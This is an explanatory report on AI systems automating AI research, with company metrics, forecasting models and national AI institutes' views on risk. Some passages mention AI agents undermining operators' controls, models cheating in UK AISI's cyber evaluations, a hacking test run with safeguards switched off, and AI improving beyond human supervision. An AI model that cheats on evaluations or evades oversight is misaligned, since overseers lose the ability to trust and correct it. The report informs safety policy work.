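# International collaboration among national AI safety institutes on the risks of automated AI research and development

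## What is automated AI research, and what are the national AI institutes?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It is also called automated AI research and development, or AI R&D automation. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now give a growing share of this work to their own models. The models write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

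Governments care about automated AI research because more capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. In November 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explained the concern in its *Technical primer*, a paper for general readers. Automation could bring forward AI abilities that help people mount cyber attacks or misuse biology, faster than anyone can measure those abilities or build safeguards against them. The institute also wrote that progress could slow down, and that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation will go.

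UK AISI is one of several national AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks. A network of these institutes, founded in 2024, includes nine countries and the European Union. They have reason to work together because only a few companies, most of them American, build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), but these models affect every country that uses or competes with them.

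### How a frontier model is made

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to interpret and generate text. The Belfer Center at Harvard explains that they typically do this by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numerical parameters. An AI agent is a model that can use tools and work through many steps without new input at each one, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. In AI research, the tools are mostly a code editor, a command line and a share of the company's computer chips.

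Work on a model begins with data. Engineers gather text and code, remove low-quality material and decide how much of each kind to use. Poor data leads to poor predictions, as the online guide *Understanding AI* explains. AI agents can write the filtering code and also create data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, lists dataset creation among the tasks that AI can demonstrably perform.

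The next stage is pretraining, the large-scale run. The model predicts a token, the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats an enormous number of times. Somebody has to launch the run and then monitor it for faults. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone have a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. This gap is a reason to distrust any claim that AI has automated "training" as a whole.

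A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fix this first with instruction tuning, which trains the model on many examples of tasks and correct responses, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents can write the tasks and the scoring code, and search for better training recipes. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent four rounds testing training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model, using each round's results to change its next experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. Agents are best suited to problems like this, where the goal is to raise a defined score.

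Developers test the model throughout this process, measuring what it can do and looking for dangerous behaviour and bugs. An agent can write test questions, run them by the thousand and summarise the results. It is harder to judge whether a high score reflects real ability or a flaw in the test, and a wrong judgement affects later decisions about the model.

AI research also depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run across many machines, recovers from failures and serves the model to users. At OpenAI, agents now handle some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents are much less reliable at writing the code that serves models, where OpenAI estimates a success rate of 25%.

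Someone also has to decide what is worth trying at each of these stages. Epoch AI divides research into six phases: choosing directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used this scheme to classify its coding agents' activity. OpenAI found that activity grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained rare. Owen and Bye identify a related gap in the ability to conduct a research project from start to finish.

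Anthropic might argue that its model Claude has already done research end to end. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Claude agents worked for more than 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and came close to solving it. But people chose the problem, and how much research AI can do end to end depends a good deal on whether that choice counts as part of the research.

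Epoch also has a scale for how much of a task people have handed over to AI. At level AL3 the AI collaborates with a person, and at AL4 it leads the task under supervision, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. So when Anthropic says that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development, it means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under supervision, not that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research programme.

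### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

Automated AI research is a practice distinct from "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", though people often use the three terms interchangeably. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the term to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, which includes using a good coding assistant.

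Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most automated form of that practice, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and those successors do the same. UK AISI uses the term roughly this way, for full automation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* emphasizes that the improvements compound, since a system improves itself and the improved version makes the next improvement. OpenAI defines RSI much more loosely, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the whole industry is divided in this way, with some companies counting any feedback from AI on model improvement and others counting only fully autonomous work.

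On the loose definition, RSI has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. On the strict definition, nobody has achieved it. OpenAI wrote in September 2026, in a post that Mint quotes, that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, using the strict sense when he warns of "systems that could build themselves without human control". An international ban on RSI in the loose sense would outlaw coding assistants, while a ban in the strict sense would affect nothing that any company is known to have done so far. The strict definition is more useful, but a treaty or guideline would have to specify which definition applies.

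One way to avoid the either-or is to use a scale, such as the five-level one that researchers in China proposed in a September 2026 preprint, which Live Science describes. At the lowest level, people lead development. At higher levels, systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually improve their own methods of improvement. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks the top of any such scale is fantasy. He argues that a system cannot recursively improve unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Hardware and testing do seem to be bottlenecks, but it is less clear that they rule out recursive improvement, since a system might improve a long way on the chips it already has.

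An intelligence explosion is a large and rapid acceleration of AI capabilities caused by automated AI research. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in the 1960s that the first smarter-than-human machine would set one off and leave human intelligence "far behind", as CSET recounts. How fast capabilities improve is a separate question from who does the research. If AI systems did every step of building their successors, but each generation still needed a year of computing time on scarce chips, that would be recursive self-improvement without an explosion. Capabilities might also advance rapidly with humans still formally in the loop, if people kept choosing the research directions while agents made everything else ten times faster.

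In a survey cited in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion, which is a weaker claim than saying it probably will. Participants in CSET's workshop reached no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. According to the workshop's report, new data may not settle the question, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

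### Internal deployment, testing and limits

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before the public can use it or without any public release. This is the kind of deployment that matters most for automated AI research. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), UK AISI told the prime minister in a letter of 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and that some models may never reach the market. A safety test timed to the public launch would come after the model had already helped to build its successor.

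Anthropic has begun to treat internal use of its models as a step that needs its own safeguard. It announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to create successors, according to Τα Νέα's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that draws on Reuters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier proposed 60 to 90 days.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some basics on which the institutes agree. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they design the test. They should also decide whether they want to measure the system's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. It is very important when testing for automated research, because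 a model that fails at a research task with a bare prompt may succeed with better tools and more computing time, and a company that wants its research done has good reason to supply both.

Evaluations inform risk management, which in its simplest form is a cycle of five steps. For example, a company's agents might submit changes to the code that trains its next model. The company first identifies the risk that a faulty or malicious change could affect that model unnoticed. It then sets a limit, such as allowing no change into a training run until someone other than its author has reviewed it. Next, it measures how many changes get through without review, and it reduces that number by narrowing the agents' permissions or adding reviewers. Finally, it reports the result to someone who can object, and repeats the cycle for the next model.

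One way to set the limit is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. Self-improvement still has no shared threshold, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. According to Inc. Russia's summary, UK AISI's letter warned that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within that level.

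Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party confirm another's claim or commitment without relying on trust. One method is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

Incident response is a separate discipline that applies after something has gone wrong. US agencies have published ten voluntary practices for when AI agents in training or testing act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov, the phases are preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

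### What the institutes are

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves in their joint mission statement as "technical organisations" that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest solutions. UK AISI, for instance, is a directorate of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of its experts using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The institute reports such findings to the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the weakness, and the testers then try again.

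The UK AI Security Institute cannot approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. Neither can most of its counterparts. They test and advise, and few can compel a company to do anything. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces part of the AI Act.

The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and works through voluntary agreements and standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells its evaluators to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not automated AI research. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it an awkward partner for writing common guidelines.

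The UK and US institutes have both been renamed. The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* includes the minister's assurance that the institute's work would not change. The US dropped "Safety" that June, when the commerce secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). The US name changed again in 2026 to include "Super Intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order had told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not indicate what the systems can do.

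The network also changed its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The table lists its ten members and the year each government announced or opened its body.

| Member | Institute | Year | Earlier names |
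|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2025 | |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | 2024 | |
| European Union | European AI Office | 2024 | |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 2025 | |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | |
| Kenya | Joined through a government office, without a separate institute | | |
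| Republic of Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | AI Safety Institute (to February 2025) |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | US AI Safety Institute (to June 2025); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (to 2026) |

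China and India have formed similar institutes, The Indian Express notes, but neither country belongs to the network.

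## How much AI research do AI systems already do, and how fast could that speed progress?

AI systems now write most of the new code at several frontier developers, and at Anthropic they lead about a quarter of research tasks. How much this speeds up AI progress is far less clear. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Most of the evidence is therefore what companies have chosen to publish about themselves. Outsiders have also run some tests and studied one company at length from the inside.

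### What the companies count

The most quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. Business Standard reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, its software-engineering agent. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure than the article itself, which says "more than 80 percent."

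Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research, because when code is easier to produce, people build things they would once have skipped. In an Anthropic survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. The company acknowledges that these figures probably overstate the gain. The survey result is best read as a generous estimate, since respondents had to imagine doing their current jobs without the tools, and they work for the company that sells them.

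Anthropic's index of research "led" by Claude comes closer to what governments want to know. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026. By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI already plays a substantial part in more than 90% of the research work, according to Inc. Russia's summary of UK AISI's November letter.

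Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the graders may overlook the same problems as the systems they grade. The index also has a cut-off for what counts as leading a task, so a modest gain in reliability could move many tasks past it within a few months. Claude may therefore have improved less between February and August than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. Anthropic published two other measures alongside the index, one of how well it oversees its agents and one of how it divides its computing power. The computing measure deserves more attention than it has had, because chips may limit research more than labour does.

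In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. The restriction to well-defined tasks matters because defining the problem is a large part of research. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

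According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, roughly twelve times as much as at the start of 2026, when the figure was about half a day. In September, this work would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding stock, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. These figures measure input, and six agent-days could produce six days of useful results or many failed runs. If agents were as productive as human colleagues, each researcher would now get about seven times as much done, which is hard to reconcile with how often people have to step in. UK AISI cautions in its letter that much of the data comes from the developers' own assessments.

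### What agents can do on tests

METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintains the best-known independent measure of what agents can do. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes how the horizon has grown.

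| Year | Model | Approximate 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (High) | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about seven and a half times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or roughly once every five months. Clark adds that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, thought it reasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026, which would take another three doublings within the year. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks could not confirm Cotra's forecast. To measure longer horizons, METR has to add longer tasks, and each one needs a reliable estimate of how long it would take a person.

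A model with a 12-hour horizon also can't necessarily replace a researcher for 12 hours. It fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, which research often lacks.

Cyber tests show a similar trend. ITPro reports that, by UK AISI's measurements, the hacking tasks that AI could finish without human help were at first getting twice as long every eight months. By February 2026, they needed less than five months to double. The strongest models since then have improved even faster. Hacking differs from AI research, but both require an agent to write code, run it and recover from its own mistakes over many hours.

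PostTrainBench is closer to AI research itself, because it tests whether an agent can improve a pretrained model through further training. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that a start-up called Intology beat the human baseline with its Locus software, but only by using huge amounts of computing power. This matters for forecasting, because a company that needs far more chips to replace a researcher has mostly exchanged one constraint on its research for another.

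The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a Claude experiment on whether weak models can supervise strong ones. Nine agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. They scored their methods by how much of a performance gap they recovered. In this kind of research, the gap is usually the difference between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

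Two people work perhaps 80 hours in a week, so the agents had about ten times as many hours. But 800 hours split among nine agents is less than four days of continuous running, and $18,000 would not pay two researchers at a frontier developer for ten weeks. The result is therefore impressive for its low cost and short calendar time, but much less so as a comparison of skill. The problem also had a score that the agents could try to raise.

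In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. But this is one of the few tests in which people with no stake in the model judged the quality of the research, which a benchmark can't score.

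Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly by taking difficult points in real research sessions and testing whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025. Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude, so the figure is a baseline for tracking progress rather than a limit.

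Sceptics find support in this evidence. Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, thinks that years of attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, Mint reports. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. By contrast, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks Anthropic's charts show research moving "closer and closer to fully autonomous". Both sides may be right about their own evidence, since the share of research tasks that AI can do has risen steeply, but there is much less sign that AI has started to produce ideas that change what everybody else works on.

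### How much faster has research become?

None of these measures captures how much AI speeds up progress. Measuring that requires an estimate of how quickly a company would have progressed without AI doing any of the research, and no company runs an experiment to find out.

METR made the most serious attempt at an estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to a German version of METR's summary that uncutnews.ch published as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They conducted interviews and saw internal data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, benchmark results for internal models, and Anthropic's own analyses of acceleration and forecasts for future models.

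The public cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said that this information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement much more than they should have to on a question this important.

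On the day METR published, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. The "group" is almost certainly METR. AI may not be responsible for all of this speedup, since a company can also move faster by hiring more people or buying more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it more than triples in a year. If Anthropic's own stock grew nearly as fast, chips could account for a good part of the doubling, and AI researchers for the rest.

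OpenAI has suggested measuring the pace of AI progress by its results. In late 2026, it published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A faster fall in perplexity than before would be evidence that progress had sped up, whatever companies claimed about their agents. However, perplexity covers only pretraining and misses gains from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the improvement in agents. It also doesn't show whether gains came from better research or more computing power.

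All of these numbers are hard for outsiders to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog *Tech Trenches*, makes this point bluntly. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved its next pretraining run from November to January, outsiders had only the company's own documents as evidence of either date. Dates are among the simplest facts about the pace of development, and if outsiders can't check those, they have little hope of checking an estimate that depends on a comparison with a world without AI researchers.

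### Why automating most of the work can change little

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster, well short of ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the total speed-up is

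1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run in parallel. The table applies the law to several shares of automated work.

| Share of work that AI speeds up (f) | AI does it 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
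| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The first row uses the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic. If those tasks had once taken 26% of the company's research time, and Claude now did them instantly, research would run only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's index counts tasks rather than time, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. It shows why a company could truthfully report both a large rise in automation and a modest gain in speed. Similarly, if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time writing code and now write it eight times as fast, their work overall goes about 1.3 times as fast.

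The last column shows why some people expect a sudden change. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the maximum speed-up from 5 to 10, and going from 90% to 99% raises it to 100. Most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks that people were slowing down. On this view, years of slow gains could still be followed by very fast progress, so the modest speed-ups of 2026 are weak evidence about 2028.

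Amdahl's law is an imperfect model of research because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A company whose agents can run experiments cheaply will run many more of them, including some that it would never have paid people to do, so the true gain could be larger than the formula suggests. The gain could also be smaller, because somebody has to spend time reviewing what the agents produce, which wasn't previously part of the project.

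Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that tasks such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised could be among the last to be automated. Such tasks can be hard to predict. Designing new algorithms looked like one of the jobs safer from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system started doing it.

Computing power is a more general limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and some methods can only be tested properly in a large training run. If a thousand automated researchers shared the chips that once served a hundred people, they would spend much of their time waiting. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI's letter lists a shortage of computing power among the things that could slow progress, along with a shortage of new training data and AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their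 own.

That last limit, on judgement, matters more because chips are scarce. When chips limit how many experiments can be run, most of a researcher's value lies in choosing the right ones. An agent that proposes a hundred plausible experiments but can't tell which three are worth running saves little time. Evidence about agents' judgement would therefore be more useful than another count of merged code, but there is very little of it.

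### When would progress feed on itself?

Amdahl's law describes how much a fixed set of AI systems speeds up research, but the research also improves those systems. UK AISI's *Technical primer* notes that each generation shapes the next more strongly as AI does a greater share of the work. According to World Commerce Review, better AI does more research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and whether this feedback loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on which effect is stronger.

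In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a scenario in which AI speeds up AI progress while the number of chips stays the same. AI systems would improve only through software, such as better architectures, training methods and data, so progress would not have to wait for new chip factories, which take years to build. Forethought argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

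The standard way to describe the contest is with r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. An r of 2 means that quality doubles twice each time research doubles, and an r of 0.5 means that research must double twice for quality to double once.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that twice as capable software does twice as much research per month, and that adding researchers in parallel never brings diminishing returns. Take r = 2, and count all the research done so far as one unit. The next doubling of capability requires the total to grow from 1 to about 1.41 units, so the AI systems have to do 0.41 units of work. The doubling after that requires growth from 1.41 to 2 units, or 0.59 units of work. This is more work, but the systems now do it twice as fast, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling took 12 months,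 the second takes 8.5 and the third 6.

With r = 0.5, the doublings get slower instead. The first doubling requires 3 units of work and the second requires 12. The second therefore involves four times the work at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. The pattern continues, with doublings taking 12 months, then 24, then 48. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. The dividing line is r = 1, where progress is exponential and every doubling takes 12 months.

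If r stayed at 2, the model would imply infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That can't happen, so r must fall or some other limit must slow progress before then. The model is therefore of little use for predicting how far an explosion would go, though it might still describe how one would begin.

The assumption about parallel work is very important and probably false. Two research teams often try the same thing, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. Suppose that doubling the number of automated researchers multiplied their progress by only about 1.4. Then even with r = 2, the three doublings would take 12 months each, and there would be no explosion. The assumption that research grows in step with capability is also doubtful if the number of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but chips used for that aren't available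 for experiments. Better methods could also reduce the compute that experiments need, though this seems more true of small experiments than of discoveries that only show up at the scale of a full training run.

A great deal depends on r, and published estimates of it deserve little weight. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how much research went into it. But companies hired more researchers and bought more chips during the same years, so it's hard to tell which produced the gains. The distinction matters a lot because a software explosion would add researchers much faster than chips. Also, r may change over time, and a value from decades of human research may not apply to millions of copies of the same model. With this much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.2 is hardly distinguishable from one of 0.8, yet the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold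 for a software explosion.

Expert guesses vary almost as widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports interviews in which AI researchers put the possible speed-up at 2 to 20 times. It also describes a scenario by the researcher Tom Davidson that goes much further. At a speed-up of 2 times, a year of progress would take six months, and institutions would struggle but might adapt. At 20 times, it would take less than three weeks, shorter than the time METR spent inside Anthropic.

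### How soon?

The people closest to the work expect more automation soon, though many of them have a commercial interest in saying so. Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI uses that term loosely, so this is a weaker prediction than Clark's. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing on 30 November that no AI system can yet produce its own successor, but that one might be able to soon.

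Researchers outside the companies have contributed to some of these forecasts. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations extend trends like METR's time horizon, which is based on tasks with clear criteria for success, so they may not apply to research that lacks such criteria.

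UK AISI, which has no product to sell, has moved in the same direction. It wrote to the prime minister that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, UK AISI suggests that AI's role in building AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, but it calls this conjecture and says it does not know when progress would accelerate or by how much.

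Better data would narrow the range of views, but perhaps not in time. The CSET workshop participants judged that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research, and that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect in advance or rule out. Amdahl's law suggests one reason. If the last few per cent of tasks hold back most of the speed-up, a company three months from a large acceleration could publish almost the same figures as one that will stay stuck for a decade.

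## What can go wrong when AI systems do AI research?

Automated AI research carries risks even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. New abilities may arrive before anyone has built tests or safeguards for them, and agents may produce more work than people can check. A model that behaves badly, or that an outsider has tampered with, could pass its faults on to the next model. Governments may not learn what the strongest systems can do until companies have used them for months. The first company or country to automate its research could gain a lead that nobody else can close.

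### UK AISI's letter to the prime minister

UK AISI raised most of these concerns in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, which the government published the next day. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. They concluded that, if nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

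Some press coverage made the letter sound more confident than it was. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times attributed to the letter the statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript of the parliamentary committee where Burnham read from the letter. In the transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment after the quotation ends.

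The letter is firmer about safety. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, though this is not a prediction that the techniques will fail. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of German coverage, they also wrote that there is no known way to fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend. No engineer can fully guarantee anything, but aircraft makers have long records of how often their designs fail in conditions like those of normal use, while AI developers have no such record for a system that doesn't exist yet.

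Inc. Russia reports that the letter draws on three years of research into what frontier models can do, how they behave and how well safeguards work, and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. UK AISI has tested safeguards itself, but it has to rely on the companies for most of what it knows about how fast their research is going. The case for worrying about safeguards therefore seems stronger than the case for worrying about the pace of research.

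### New abilities can arrive before the tests for them

Faster AI research leaves institutes less time to build tests for dangerous capabilities, and leaves developers less time after testing to design safeguards and check that they work. A test must be hard enough to tell strong models apart, and building one can take months.

Suppose an institute designs a test with tasks four times as long as current models can complete. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, models will catch up with the test in 16 months. If it doubles every three months, they will catch up in six, so a test that took six months to build would be out of date by the time it was ready.

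UK AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI models' hacking ability, and planned to use it for several months. In late 2026, models got through its defences the first time the institute tested them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. De Zoete told reporters that he had expected the tests to last much longer.

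Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which agents started with access to a network but no passwords, and had to take administrative control of the part used for research. UK AISI gave them only the objective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two and a half months later, needed 15.4 hours and $168.

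UK AISI listed many caveats to the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, had no cloud services and lacked some recent software updates. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

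These caveats limit what the result shows about real attacks, but they don't help with the measurement problem. Once every strong model passes a test, a new model will get the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better. UK AISI has found other weaknesses in such tests. It reported in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also shown that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

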